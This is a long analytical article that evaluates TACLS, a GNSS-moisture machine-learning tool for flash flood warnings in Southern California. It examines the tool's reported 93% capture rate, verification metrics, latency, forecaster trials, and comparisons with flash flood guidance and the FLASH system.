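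An overall rate can also hide poor performance on one kind of storm. Suppose a test included 70 warnings from atmospheric rivers, 28 from monsoon storms and 2 from Hilary, and the software captured 69, 22 and 2 of them. The overall rate would be 93%, but the monsoon rate would be only 79%. SOPAC reports that the model "generalized" across all three kinds of storm but doesn't give a separate rate for each. The monsoon rate would be especially informative because small thunderstorms can fall between stations.

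### Detection rate, false alarm ratio and critical success index

Forecasters usually score yes-or-no alerts with a two-by-two table. Here the target event is a warning:

| | Warning issued | No warning issued |
|---|---|---|
| Software gives an alert | Hit (H) | False alarm (F) |
| Software gives no alert | Miss (M) | Correct rejection |

Three common measures follow from it:

Detection rate = H / (H + M)

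False alarm ratio = F / (H + F)

Critical success index = H / (H + M + F)

The critical success index is the number of cases with both an alert and a warning, divided by the number with at least one of them. It is 1 for perfect software and falls with every miss or false alarm. It leaves out correct rejections because dry days are so common and so easy to classify that they would dominate the score. The equitable threat score, which Trentini and colleagues used for rainfall forecasts, is the same index corrected for hits expected by chance.

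The detection rate provides little information by itself, as an invented example shows. A test contains 100 cases with a warning and 10,000 without one. In every row below, the software captures 93 of the 100 warnings, a detection rate of 93%.

| Unwarned cases that the software flags | False alarms | False alarm ratio | Critical success index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 100 | 52% | 0.47 |
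| 5% | 500 | 84% | 0.16 |

At a false positive rate of 0.1%, nine in ten alerts match a warning, which would be an excellent result. At 5%, more than five in six alerts are false. The published 93% is consistent with all of these rows.

The ratio of warned to unwarned cases matters here, as it did for the Israeli classifiers, and depends on what the researchers count as a case. If each five-minute reading is a case, a station with two three-hour warnings a year has 72 warned cases and about 105,000 unwarned ones. Software that flags 93% of the warned cases and 1% of the unwarned ones produces 67 hits and about 1,050 false alarms, a false alarm ratio of 94%. To lower that ratio to 50%, the software could flag at most about one in 1,600 unwarned readings. Testing only on days with notable storms removes most of the quiet cases, which lowers the false alarm ratio without any change to the software.

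### What counts as a capture

The model produces a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold for issuing an alert. Lowering the threshold from 50% to 10% can only increase the number of warnings captured and the number of false alarms. The detection rate therefore depends on the threshold, which a developer can set freely. The best way to report such a model's performance is to show the detection rate and false alarms across all thresholds, or at least the false alarms at the threshold forecasters would use.

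The rule for matching an alert to a warning can have an even larger effect. Software that ignores the weather and gives an alert at random in 5% of all hours at each station would have 30 chances to match a warning that lasts three hours and covers ten stations. If a single alert anywhere in the polygon counts as a capture, it would capture 1 − 0.95³⁰, or 79%, of such warnings. If half the stations have to give an alert in the same hour, it would capture about 0.02%.

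TACLS's alerts are surely much better than random, since they come from a measurement related to rain. Still, capturing 93% of warnings would be impressive under a strict rule for counting hits but only modestly better than chance under the loosest one. The same rule has to apply to quiet periods, so if one alert at one station is enough for a hit, one alert at one station on a quiet day has to count as a false alarm.

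The result also depends on how long before a flood an alert can come and still count as a detection. In July 2013, moisture at the desert stations passed the local guide value about 45 hours before the first report of flooding. An alert issued then would count as an early detection under a two-day window, but as a false alarm under a six-hour window, perhaps followed by a hit.

### The Christmas 2025 run

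NASA also ran TACLS on data from the floods of Christmas week 2025. In March, NASA wrote that the software "successfully demonstrated where in California flash flooding would occur". The accompanying map overlays the software's warning probabilities, in shades of red, on the Weather Service's flash flood warning areas, in blue. It does not mark where water flooded roads or houses. The map therefore shows agreement between the software's output and the forecasters' warnings, which is not enough to support NASA's claim about where flooding would occur.

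The run is better evidence than the main test in one respect. Its storms happened two years after the 2017 to 2023 period ended, so the researchers probably had not trained the model on them, while the storms in the main test may resemble, or even overlap with, the training data. But the run covers only one week in one season, and winter storms bring rain over wide areas, which makes it easier for two large areas on a map to coincide.

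The amount of red area outside the blue also matters. Suppose that warnings covered 20% of a region and the software flagged 60% of it, including nearly all of the warned part. The map would look successful because red would cover almost all the blue, but about two thirds of the flagged area would have had no warning. NASA gives no such percentages.

A single map also can't show whether the software's alert came before the warning. The Los Angeles County warning of 24 December began at 5:56 a.m. To give forecasters an extra half hour, the alert would have needed to reach their screens by 5:26. With a latency of 15 to 30 minutes, the software would have had to detect the danger in readings from about 5 a.m. A series of maps, each marked with the time it became available, would show whether it did.

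### Warnings, reports and floods

Issued warnings, reported floods and actual floods are different targets, and software can predict one well and another poorly.

| Target | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A warning | An official notice with a polygon, a start and an end | Records a forecaster's judgment of the danger |
| A reported flood | Calls from police, spotters and residents, and stream gauge readings | Depends on a person or gauge being in the right place |
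| A flood that happened | No complete record | Researchers can only estimate it from reports, gauges and traces left by the water |

The Kerr County flood shows how far apart the times of a warning, the flooding and the first rescue reports can be, even in a disaster that investigators studied closely. Forecasters issued the warning at 1:14 a.m. based on radar. The river gauge at Hunt reached flood stage at about 3 a.m. There was no gauge upstream of Hunt on the South Fork of the Guadalupe River, so no one measured when the flood began along that stretch. The first reports of rescues, both along that stretch and in Hunt, appear in the forecast office's call logs by 5:40 a.m.

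The warning had a lead time of 106 minutes if the Hunt gauge marks the start of the flood, or 266 minutes if the rescue reports do. People upstream had less time than either figure if the water reached them before it reached Hunt.

Flood reports also depend on whether someone answers when forecasters call. According to the Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General, forecasters began calling county officials for information at about 3:38 a.m. They reached the sheriff's office at 4:32 and the emergency management coordinator at 6:19. A flash flood at night in a Southern California desert canyon may go unreported. The official record would then count a correct warning as a false alarm, or omit a flood that had no warning.

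### How the Weather Service scores its own warnings

The Weather Service has long compared its warnings with actual floods. *NWS watch/warning verification* (1987) gives detection rates, false alarm ratios, critical success indexes and lead times for flash floods from 1980 through 1985. The agency's form for such statistics, which the National Research Council reproduced in a 2005 report, has separate counts of warnings that were and weren't confirmed by a flood, and of floods with and without a warning. The agency also calculates the share of floods with a lead time above zero, according to the National Academies.

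The definitions are the same as in the two-by-two table above, but the target is different. The Weather Service calculates its detection rate by dividing warned floods by all reported floods, while TACLS's 93% is captured warnings divided by all warnings. The two percentages therefore can't be used to compare the software with forecasters, who would score 100% on the TACLS measure however many floods they had missed.

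The Inspector General's April 2026 review gives recent official figures for lead time but not for detection rate or false alarm ratio. The Weather Service's goal is at least 65 minutes between a flash flood warning and the flood. NOAA's *Severe weather warnings for flash floods* explains that the national lead time figure is an average over all reported flash floods in a fiscal year, including those with no warning or no advance notice. Since the 2010 fiscal year, the agency has checked each warning against the area it covers instead of the whole county.

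Average lead time can meet the 65-minute goal while many people get no notice. For example, three floods with lead times of 120, 75 and 0 minutes average exactly 65. NOAA and the Inspector General disagreed over this in the Kerr County case. The warning for Hunt came 106 minutes before the river reached flood stage, but the warning for Kerrville, about 9.5 miles downstream, came only 26 minutes before. NOAA objected that 65 minutes is a target for the average, not for single events, and that the local office had averaged 99.09 minutes over 43 flash floods between 2 and 6 July. The Inspector General replied that an average would hide the differences between communities.

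A single lead time depends too much on the storm to measure an office's skill, and an average does not describe what happened in Kerrville. The TACLS researchers should publish the full range of lead times, including lead times of zero.

A model that learns from warnings can also learn their shortcomings. If TACLS reproduced every warning perfectly, at the moment the forecaster issued it, its alert for Kerrville would also have come 26 minutes before the flood. It would miss every flood that forecasters missed and repeat their false alarms. It would be a good backup for a busy office, but it would not give the public more lead time.

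The model can also learn the habits of local forecasters. The Austin/San Antonio office decided to tag all its flash flood warnings with "considerable" or "catastrophic" damage, because the lowest level does not trigger alerts on mobile phones. A model trained on these tags would rate every flash flood there as highly destructive. TACLS covers other offices, and its researchers have not described using the tags. But forecasters everywhere weigh the harm of missing a flood against the harm of a false alarm, and a model trained on their warnings learns both the weather patterns and how forecasters make that trade-off.

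### From matching warnings to predicting floods

Concluding that TACLS predicts floods because it captured 93% of past warnings requires several assumptions. The most basic is that the software gives no alert when there is no warning. Otherwise, a capture provides little information, and there are no published figures on this.

The inference also assumes that floods usually follow warnings. Forecasters may issue a warning when they consider flooding more than 80% likely, so even if they judge the odds perfectly, up to one warning in five could end without a flood. Some unconfirmed warnings probably preceded floods that nobody saw. The assumption is reasonable overall, but how strong it is depends on what share of the warnings in the test were confirmed, which the researchers could look up.

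For the 93% figure to show how well TACLS detects floods, floods must also usually receive warnings. The test cannot check this because it counts only issued warnings as events. If TACLS correctly flags a flood that received no warning, the test counts a false alarm. In training, the model may also have learned to treat the moisture before such a flood as harmless.

Capturing 93% of issued warnings is compatible with different flood detection rates. Suppose, using invented figures, that forecasters issued 100 warnings, 60 with a flood and 40 without, and that another 20 floods occurred without a warning. The software captures 93 of the warnings. If the seven it missed were all real floods and it also missed the 20 unwarned floods, it detected 53 of 80 floods, or 66%. If the seven were all warnings without a flood and it flagged the 20 unwarned floods, it detected all 80. Even if it gave no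 alerts outside the warnings, 33 to 40 of its 93 alerts would have had no flood, a false alarm ratio of 35 to 43%.

Another assumption is that the software and the forecasters reached their conclusions separately, which would make their agreement stronger evidence for both. But forecasters in San Diego and Oxnard were already using GNSS moisture data, so some of the warnings from 2017 to 2023 may reflect the same readings that the model received. SOPAC describes GNSS as independent evidence, which is fair in comparison with radar or satellites, but less so in a test against the decisions of forecasters who were already using it. The effect is probably limited, since forecasters rely mainly on radar and rain measurements when they issue a warning.

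Finally, future storms have to resemble past ones in the ways that affect the model's predictions. The atmosphere's basic behavior changes slowly, but a wildfire can change the ground in a day. SOPAC does not list burn scars among the model's inputs, so the 7% of warnings that the software missed may well include some for freshly burned slopes in ordinary winter storms. A list of the missed warnings would be more useful to forecasters than a more precise detection rate. The misses hardly matter if they are mostly marginal warnings that ended without a flood, but if they are mostly warnings for debris flows below burn scars, forecasters need to know that the tool is weak where a small amount of rain can kill.

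### The case for using warnings

The researchers had good practical reasons to choose warnings, which are mapped, timed and plentiful. Graham (2026), the director of the Weather Service, counted 5,230 flash flood warnings nationwide in 2025. Few of these were for Southern California, but the format stays the same from year to year, and a model for another region could use warnings in the same way. *Short-Range Forecasting of Flash Flood Warnings With Deep Learning* (Chladny, 2026) also trains a neural network to predict warnings.

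Flood records are much scarcer. Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni predicted floods at stream gauges but had only 107 usable flood events. A gauge reliably shows whether one point on a stream flooded, but not whether the next canyon did.

A warning can also record a forecaster's judgment that a situation was dangerous, which a flood record lacks. Two storms may be equally dangerous even if only one drops its heaviest rain on a populated valley. A model trained on flood reports would count only that storm, while one trained on warnings would treat both as dangerous. The second approach is arguably better for a tool meant to alert forecasters to risk.

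Capturing 93% of issued warnings also fits the team's aim, which Yehuda Bock told NASA was "to give meteorologists a tool to help decision making for flash flood warnings". Such a tool would be valuable if it reliably recognized dangerous conditions half an hour before a busy forecaster did, even if it never identified a flood that the forecaster would have missed.

These reasons justify training on warnings, but they justify testing only on warnings less well. A neural network may need thousands of examples to learn from, but a few dozen well-documented floods would be enough for a rough test. The researchers could score the existing model's alerts against stream gauges and confirmed reports. This test would be incomplete in remote areas, but it would show whether any alerts counted as false alarms matched real floods, and whether many counted as hits matched warnings that no flood followed.

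### Lead time before the warning and before the flood

The value of "early" depends on what the alert is earlier than. The time from a TACLS alert to a flood has two parts:

Time from alert to flood = time from alert to warning + time from warning to flood

Forecasters already provide the time between the warning and the flooding. TACLS can add only the time between its alert and the warning, which is negative if the alert arrives after the warning. The July 2013 floods are a convenient example because the times are known. Forecasters issued a warning at 3:43 a.m., and the first report of flooding came at 4:00. The alert times in the table are invented.

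| Alert reaches the forecaster | Before the warning | Before the flood report |
|---|---|---|
| 2:43 a.m. | 60 minutes | 77 minutes |
| 3:33 a.m. | 10 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 3:53 a.m. | 10 minutes too late | 7 minutes |

In the first row, the alert could have increased the warning time from 17 minutes to as much as 77 if the forecaster had acted on it immediately. In the last row, a developer could truthfully report that the software predicted the flood seven minutes ahead, even though the public already had a warning.

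Because of latency, a detection that seems to come before a warning may actually arrive after it. A reading taken at 3:25 is 18 minutes older than a warning issued at 3:43, but if it takes 30 minutes to process, it appears on the screen at 3:55, 12 minutes after the warning. In a simulation with archived data, researchers can easily use the time of the reading by mistake instead of the time it would have appeared, because all the readings are already on the disk. SOPAC does not say which time the researchers used for the early detections.

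It also doesn't give the number of events in the "subset" or the number of minutes the software gained. The wording implies that in the remaining events the software detected the danger no earlier than the forecasters, or missed it. That would not be surprising, because forecasters around Los Angeles have often issued warnings while the heaviest rain was still offshore, where there are no ground stations. They may have less advance notice of summer storms, so the software might gain more time with those storms if it can detect them reliably.

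Any software that issues alerts often can also be expected to issue a few early. If it flags a region for several hours on every humid day, some of those alerts will precede a warning. Early detections are evidence of predictive skill only if similar alerts are much rarer on humid days without a warning. So readers need the missing false alarm figures to assess the claim about lead time, as they do for the 93%.

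### Tests that would answer the open questions

The archived data and past warnings should be enough for several of the tests in the table. The others need new storms or forecasters' help.

| Question | Test |
|---|---|
| Can the software tell dangerous storms from other humid weather? | Run it on every hour of several complete years, with the alert level fixed in advance, and count all alerts |
| Does the neural network improve on a simple rule? | Compare it with an alert whenever the wet delay is far above normal for the station, with both set to the same number of false alarms |
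| Does it work equally well in each kind of storm? | Report atmospheric rivers, monsoon storms and tropical remnants separately |
| Does it predict floods? | Score it against stream gauges and confirmed reports, including floods that had no warning |
| Is it earlier than the forecasters? | Compare the time each alert would have reached the screen with the time of the warning, for all events |
| Does it work on new storms? | Stop changing the software and record its live alerts for at least a full winter and a full monsoon season |
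| Does it lead to earlier warnings? | Have forecasters work through the same past storms with and without it |

The comparison with a simple rule usually gets too little attention. If a fixed threshold, such as the forecasters' 35 mm guide value for monsoon moisture, captured 90% of the warnings with the same number of false alarms, the neural network would add very little. Forecasters might then prefer the rule because they can see immediately why it gave an alert.

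To test TACLS against actual floods, researchers would have to count false alarms only in places where someone would probably have noticed a flood, such as towns, highways and streams with gauges. If an alert covers an empty canyon and no one reports a flood, it is unclear whether the alert was right. Researchers should also include floods that residents or road crews reported in areas without a warning, because a record that forecasters compile mainly by checking on their own warnings would overrepresent floods in the areas they had warned.

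The live trial would work best if forecasters could not see the alerts while it ran. Once they use the map to decide on warnings, the alerts will influence the warnings and the two will match more often, so the detection rate will rise even if the public gets no earlier notice. The researchers could log the alerts for a year before showing them to forecasters. A year may include too few warnings to establish whether the 93% figure is reliable, in which case the team would need several seasons or a larger region.

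## What the forecaster does with the output

TACLS is a decision support system, so it gives the forecaster evidence and leaves the decision to them. An automated warning system would alert the public whenever a measurement passed a set limit. That makes sense in the seconds before an earthquake's strongest shaking, when nobody has time to review a message. Flash floods usually allow more time, which a forecaster can use to weigh evidence that the software lacks, such as radar, rain gauges and the location of burn scars.

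According to NASA's June account, TACLS sends data to the map if it classifies them as a transient. The forecaster is responsible for any warning, but the software influences what the forecaster notices. If TACLS misclassifies a real surge as a data fault, the map may show nothing unusual over a canyon in danger. The forecaster could still find the surge in the station readings but would have little reason to check them.

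CIROH (2026), a hydrology research institute based at the University of Alabama, described a forecaster's duties in a workshop exercise about flooding around Hanalei, Hawaii. The forecaster monitors radar, satellite data, weather forecasts and hydrologic models, briefs county emergency managers on the risk and its uncertainty, and decides when to issue a watch, an advisory or a warning. TACLS would be another source to monitor. It could also help in the briefings, because a forecaster can tell an emergency manager about a rising probability well before the evidence justifies a public warning.

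### From Mars maps to MGViz

The software behind the TACLS map began as a tool for exploring Mars. Fred Calef, a mapping specialist at JPL, created the Multi-Mission Geographic Information System (MMGIS) for the mission that landed the Perseverance rover in February 2021. According to JPL's *Mapping the Red Planet with the Power of Open Science*, scientists around the world needed quick access to the same maps, so Calef made the system web-based and open source. Users planning the rover's route could zoom in from the whole planet to individual boulders. According to *Multi-Mission Geographic Information System*, an entry in NASA's software catalog, MMGIS is meant to show instrument data on a map in near real time, and a network of ground stations has a similar need.

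MGViz is a fork of MMGIS, meaning that its developers copied the MMGIS code and adapted it. They made it for the ESESES project, according to its public code repository, NASA-AMMOS's *MGViz*. The repository dates from March 2021, according to ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software. NASA MEaSUREs' *ES3 Project Product Updates, May 2022* (2022) introduced MGViz to users as a general viewer for GNSS data, and most of the examples concerned ground movement, so forecasters are getting a geophysics tool with a flood layer added.

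On the map, warmer colors mean a higher probability of flash flood warning conditions. A forecaster can also follow a storm's movement and view station measurements. MMGIS has a flat map, a 3D globe with terrain heights and a tool that plots elevation along a line. If the forecasters' version includes the elevation tool, they could use it to see whether moist air is approaching a steep slope.

Suppose a red patch appears over the mountains east of San Diego. The forecaster opens the data from the nearest stations and finds that the wet delay has risen steadily at all of them for three hours. That is a good reason to check the wind and the radar. If the delay had jumped at only one station, the forecaster should suspect that station's receiver.

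The forecaster also has to know what the probability refers to. A value of 70% on the TACLS map is an estimate for warning conditions, not for flooding on a particular road. The probability can change greatly depending on which event it describes. For *A Path Toward Short-Term Probabilistic Flash Flood Prediction* (2023), Martinaitis, Wilson and colleagues gave forecasters several probability maps based on the same streamflow calculation. In a typical minor flood, the probability was above 90% that someone would report a flash flood, 40 to 60% for at least minor flooding, and below 20% for moderate and major flooding.

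In 58% of 62 survey responses, forecasters rated the report probabilities as too high. In 2018, 78% of responses rated the minor flood probabilities as too low. The developers then halved the streamflow that counted as a minor flood, and the share of "too low" ratings fell to 46% in 2019. These were opinions from a small group, but they led to a useful correction. The TACLS team could check its own probabilities by using archived data to count how often warnings followed when the map showed 70%. NASA's announcements and SOPAC's summary don't include this count.

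### From a satellite signal to a phone alert

The table follows a reading from 9:00 a.m. until the public can act on it. Only the latency, which comes from SOPAC, is a published figure. The later steps use assumed times for a forecaster who responds promptly.

| Step | Time needed | Time completed |
|---|---|---|
| The station receives the signals | | 9:00 |
| The data become available and the map changes | 15 to 30 minutes | 9:15 to 9:30 |
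| The forecaster notices the change and checks other evidence | 5 to 10 minutes | 9:20 to 9:40 |
| The forecaster draws the warning area and issues the warning | 5 to 10 minutes | 9:25 to 9:50 |
| Phones, radio and television deliver it, and people read it | 2 to 5 minutes | 9:27 to 9:55 |

If the first clear sign of danger is in the 9:00 reading and the flood arrives at 10:00, people have between 5 and 33 minutes to act. If the flood arrives at 9:30, most of them learn of it too late.

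The table is optimistic in one respect, because few forecasters would issue a warning on moisture alone. A red area would more likely lead them to watch the radar there more closely, call a spotter or prepare a warning in advance, which would save a few minutes at the later steps. Small, the Weather Service meteorologist on the TACLS team, also described a modest gain, telling NASA, "We can be a little bit quicker".

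TACLS can help most before rain begins, because after that forecasters have newer information from the Weather Service's FLASH system. FLASH compares rainfall with flood thresholds every two minutes and updates its hydrologic models every ten, according to CIWRO (2025), the University of Oklahoma institute that helps maintain it. A moisture reading takes 15 to 30 minutes to arrive, and in that time FLASH updates its rainfall comparison at least seven times.

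NASA's phrase "forecasts in as little as fifteen minutes" almost certainly refers to processing time, not to how much notice people get before a flood. NASA uses it to explain that the system works in near real time, and fifteen minutes is also the lower end of SOPAC's latency. "As little as" would be an odd way to advertise lead time, since more notice is better. The neural network itself should need only seconds to process a new reading, so most of the fifteen minutes probably goes to collecting the data and estimating the delays.

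### The comparison with automatic brakes

Small compared TACLS to a car's automatic brakes, which activate when the driver has not noticed how close the car ahead is. Small told NASA, "What you may be missing is something the AI may be catching."

TACLS monitors continuously. An attentive forecaster may rarely need its help, but it is most useful when a competent forecaster is looking elsewhere. During a large storm, for example, a forecaster may be writing a warning for one county while moisture builds over another.

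TACLS changes the color of a map, and nothing happens until a forecaster looks at it, believes it and issues a warning. This makes it more like the light or chime that warns a driver of a possible collision than like automatic brakes, which slow the car even if the driver does nothing. TACLS may be easier to miss than a collision warning, because NASA and SOPAC describe a display that highlights areas and mention no sound or pop-up message. A forecaster who is too busy to notice the moisture may also miss the change on the map.

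A GNSS station also gives less direct evidence than a car's sensors, because it measures one ingredient of a possible flood rather than the distance to an obstacle. Forecasters also have fewer chances to find out how far to trust the software, because they may never learn whether an empty canyon flooded, while a driver usually learns at once whether the car braked for a good reason.

A forecaster decides whether to act on a TACLS alert, so a false one wastes a few minutes of the forecaster's time but need never reach the public. The developers can therefore accept more false alarms than they could if the system sent its own warnings. How many more depends on how many alerts forecasters have time to check.

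### Trials with forecasters

NASA and SOPAC have not reported a trial in which some forecasters used TACLS and others did not. The closest evidence comes from NOAA testbeds, where forecasters try new tools on live or archived storms.

Flora, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Usefulness of Machine Learning Severe Weather Guidance*, compared two groups over five weeks in spring 2022. Both groups could use an experimental NOAA weather model that produces a new forecast every half hour, but only one had machine learning estimates of the chance of tornadoes, large hail and damaging wind. Each group had two Weather Service forecasters and four to six other participants, many of them researchers. The organizers assigned people at random and moved them between groups during the week. Both groups mapped the risk for one-hour periods that afternoon.

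The Weather Service forecasters who had the machine learning estimates scored 20 to 25% higher for hail and wind than those who didn't, on a measure that weighs detections against false alarms across all probability levels. The gain for tornadoes was over 50%, but there were too few tornadoes for that figure to be reliable. Other participants who later rated the forecasters' maps also preferred the ones made with the estimates.

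The researchers had expected participants who were given the estimates, a concise summary, to view fewer weather products, but they reported viewing more than the group without them. Participants had mixed feelings about graphics that explained the estimates, which improved their understanding but took time to read. The group with the estimates made better forecasts but was about as confident in them as the other group was in its own. For a short-staffed office, the extra viewing and reading suggest that TACLS will at first be one more product to check, though it may still be worth the effort if the warnings improve.

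The trial showed little sign that the machine learning estimates misled forecasters, since when those who had the estimates did poorly, those without them did poorly too. But participants had only a few days with the tool, and forecasters who apply for such trials tend to be eager to try new guidance. Forecasters could still come to rely on the software too much after months in which it is usually right.

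The greater danger with TACLS may be that forecasters relax when the map shows no red, because they know the software captured 93% of past warnings. That would be a serious mistake during an ordinary winter storm over a fresh burn scar. The developers could test for this by replaying past storms with some of the red areas removed and counting how many warnings forecasters still issued.

Martinaitis and colleagues studied 140 trial flash flood warnings that participants issued during live storms in the summers of 2018 and 2019, using the streamflow probabilities. The groups were small; NOAA's severe storms laboratory counted ten participants over three weeks in the first summer (NSSL, 2018). Its report on the second summer lists 12 trial warnings that gave more lead time than the official warnings for the same places (NSSL, 2019). These show that earlier warnings were possible, but an average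 gain would also have to include the trial warnings that came no earlier than the official ones.

In a separate part of the study, the researchers replayed archived storms and added short-term rainfall forecasts to the streamflow calculation. This increased lead time, by at least 29 minutes in four events, but also raised the probability of false alarms. TACLS is likely to involve the same trade-off, since moisture is also an early and uncertain sign.

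These trials provide less evidence about how false alarms affect trust. Flora and colleagues cite research in which forecasters built trust in a tool through repeated personal experience, as they learned its usual errors and corrected for them. If so, false alarms that follow a pattern should reduce trust less than random ones. A forecaster who knows that the map turns red on most humid August afternoons can allow for that, though this habit may also lead them to dismiss a real threat.

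False alarms also take time. If a forecaster needs five minutes to check an alert and half the alerts are correct, the forecaster spends ten minutes checking for every correct alert. If only one in nine is correct, as in the invented example based on the Israeli test, that rises to 45 minutes. Few offices could spare that much time during a storm, and forecasters would have good reason to stop checking the alerts.

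*Development of a Human–Machine Mix for Forecasting Severe Convective Events*, which draws on four years of testbed work, describes forecasters using automated guidance at four levels of automation. It concludes that greater automation requires better guidance, data integration and displays to be trusted. There is still little research on how forecasters regard AI in daily forecasting. To help fill that gap, Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML*.

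### How far adoption has gone

When NASA described the project in June 2026, the Weather Service was still incorporating TACLS into its Southern California systems, as it had been in March. That appears to be the latest public account as of early December 2026.

Forecasters could consult MGViz before the integration is complete because it runs in a web browser. But a separate browser window is easy to forget during a storm, and forecasters are more likely to use the probabilities if they appear beside the radar on their usual workstation. An office could also make the map part of its routine checks before a storm.

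The best public evidence that forecasters use TACLS would be a forecast bulletin that cites it. San Diego forecasters wrote a bulletin about the GNSS readings themselves in July 2013. Small works in the same office and knows the software well, so San Diego is a likely source of the first bulletin citing TACLS.

### Getting the warning to people who can act

A severe storm hit Southern California at the start of December 2026. On 30 November, KPBS's *Heavy rain, flood threat loom for San Diego County* (2026) reported that a flood watch would take effect across San Diego County the next morning, with a heightened risk of flash flooding. The storm strengthened over record-warm coastal waters and brought extreme rain to the coast, mountains and desert, according to NASA's *Major Storm Soaks Southern California* (2026). DisasterAWARE's *Southern California Storm Dec 2026*, from a company that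 sells hazard monitoring software, counted 21 flash flood warnings.

Many people therefore had about a day's notice that flooding was possible. Roads and a mobile home park in northern San Diego County still flooded (Aere, 2026, *San Diego’s North County hit by heavy rains and winds, faces flooding*), and emergency crews in San Diego made 11 water rescues (Aere, 2026, *San Diego emergency crews made 11 water rescues from storm flooding*).

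The number of rescues does not show why each person needed rescuing. Some may have missed the warnings or received them too late, while others may have understood the danger but had no safe way to leave. TACLS could help only those whose warning came too late. People who never receive warnings need a better way to get them, and a resident without a car may need a ride more than another twenty minutes of warning.

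City officials said that work done well before the storm (early planning, a flood map and cleared storm drains) had helped the city cope better after its disastrous flood in 2024 (Ludy, 2026, *After 2024's historic flood, San Diego says months of preparation helped*). They were judging their own performance, but the explanation is plausible. A clear drain carries water away whether or not anyone reads an alert, and a flood map shows crews which streets to close when an alert arrives. DisasterAWARE also reported a levee break on Calleguas Creek, which moisture readings could not have predicted.

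Warnings also cover far more ground than floods. From 2008 to 2021, the average flash flood warning covered 2,068 square kilometers and the average flash flood only 107, according to Martinaitis and colleagues. Even when a flood is confirmed, most people in the warned area may see nothing worse than rain. About a third of warnings in recent years had no confirmed flood. People who have received several such warnings may hesitate to act on the next one, so helping forecasters draw smaller warning areas could be as valuable as giving them more time. The wide spacing of the stations limits how much TACLS can help forecasters do this.

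Visitors are especially hard to reach. According to CIROH, tourists can double Hanalei's daily population, and many don't know the terrain or the emergency procedures. A warning that names a creek is of little use to visitors who don't know where it is.

In the Kerr County flood of July 2025, forecasters did not reach the county's emergency management coordinator until about five hours after the warning. Issuing the warning an hour earlier would not have helped with anything that depended on the coordinator unless forecasters had also reached the coordinator sooner.

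## How TACLS compares with other flash flood prediction systems

Ivory Small told NASA in March 2026, "There's not really a tool like this already." That depends on how narrowly one defines the tool. Forecasters in San Diego and Oxnard had used the denser GNSS moisture data since 2012. Ziskin Ziv and Reuveni had trained software on GNSS moisture data to predict flash floods. They concluded in 2022 that it could supplement existing warning systems in near real time, though they had tested it only on archived data from nine stations. By 2024, Google researchers had built a neural network to reproduce the Weather Service's flash flood warnings without using GNSS data.

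TACLS appears to be the first system to apply a model trained on past warnings to live data from a dense GNSS network and show the result on a map meant for a forecast office. This is a narrower claim than Small's. Novelty alone doesn't show how much TACLS adds to what forecasters already have.

The table compares TACLS with two tools that US forecasters use every day and with three recent machine learning systems. One of the machine learning systems comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) and the University of Reading.

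| System | Takes in | Predicts | How far ahead | Resolution | Users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TACLS | GNSS moisture | Probability of flash flood warning conditions | Not published | Stations 20 to 40 km apart | Southern California forecasters, once integrated |
| Flash flood guidance | Soil moisture, terrain, land use | Rain needed to flood small streams | Depends on the rainfall data compared with it | 4 km | US forecasters |
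| FLASH | Radar rainfall, land surface data | Streamflow, and how unusual the rain is | Until fallen rain has run off | 1 km rainfall grid | US forecasters |
| Google's urban model | Satellite rainfall, weather forecasts, local geography | Whether a flash flood is likely | Up to 24 hours | 20 km | The public, aid organizations |
| ECMWF and Reading model | Rainfall forecasts, soil, terrain, vegetation | Probability of a reported flash flood | 1 to 5 days | 31 km | Researchers |
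| Penn State model | Weather, basin features, daily streamflow | Hourly streamflow | 24 hours, given the rainfall | One value per river basin | Researchers |

TACLS is the only one of the six systems that can issue an alert without measured or predicted rainfall. This is its main attraction, but it also makes its alerts hard to interpret on their own.

### Flash flood guidance

The National Weather Service introduced flash flood guidance after a deadly flood in Ohio in 1969, according to *CONUS-Wide Evaluation of National Weather Service Flash Flood Guidance Products* (Clark, Gourley and colleagues, 2014). Guidance is the amount of rain in a given time that would fill small streams to the top of their banks. Twelve regional river forecast centers issue it on a 4 km grid for periods of one, three and six hours, as the National Weather Service's *Gridded Flash Flood Guidance* explains. Forecasters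 compare the guidance with the rain that radar has measured or a weather model predicts.

To calculate guidance, hydrologists run a runoff model backward. They start with the runoff that would fill the stream and solve for the rain that would produce it. One common version uses this equation:

Q = (P − 0.2 · S)² / (P + 0.8 · S)

Q is the runoff, P is the rainfall, and S is the depth of water the ground can still hold, which depends on the soil, the land use and recent rain. Suppose a creek floods when 0.5 inches of water runs off the surrounding land. After a dry spell, S might be 3 inches, which gives a threshold of 2.1 inches of rain. After a wet week, S might be 1 inch, and the threshold falls to 1.2 inches. A 1.6-inch storm would exceed the threshold only after the wet week. TACLS would receive the same data in both cases if the air were equally moist.

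Rain above the threshold does not always cause a flood. In *Flash Flood and Headwater Guidance*, the National Weather Service office in New York cautions that two inches of rain in an hour may not cause a flash flood even where the guidance is 1.5 inches. The guidance also doesn't apply to urban flooding away from streams.

The river forecast center for California and Nevada adopted a different method in 2008. The method rates how readily each area floods on a scale from 1 to 10, based on slope, soil, vegetation and land use, and scales the rainfall threshold accordingly. Hydrologists can change the rating after a wildfire to account for burn scars, which SOPAC does not list among TACLS's inputs.

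Clark and colleagues compared flash flood guidance with flood reports and stream gauges from October 2006 to August 2010. When measured against the gauges, the best national critical success index for one-hour guidance was only 0.20. Regional scores ranged from 0 to 0.44. Forecasters relied on guidance for decades despite such scores, so TACLS could also be useful without being very accurate if forecasters know its weaknesses.

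### FLASH

FLASH (Flooded Locations and Simulated Hydrographs) also calculates where the water will flow. It uses radar rainfall estimates on a 1 km grid (Gourley, Flamig and colleagues, 2015, *Real-time Radar-based Flash Flood Forecast System in the U.S.*). It compares these estimates with flash flood guidance and with normal rainfall for the place, and feeds them into hydrologic models, which calculate how much rain soaks into each grid cell and how much runs off to the cells downhill.

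The models cover every grid point within radar range and do not have to be calibrated for each stream, as Gourley, Flamig and colleagues (2017) explain in *The Flooded Locations And Simulated Hydrographs (FLASH) project*, so they can be used in canyons that have never had a gauge.

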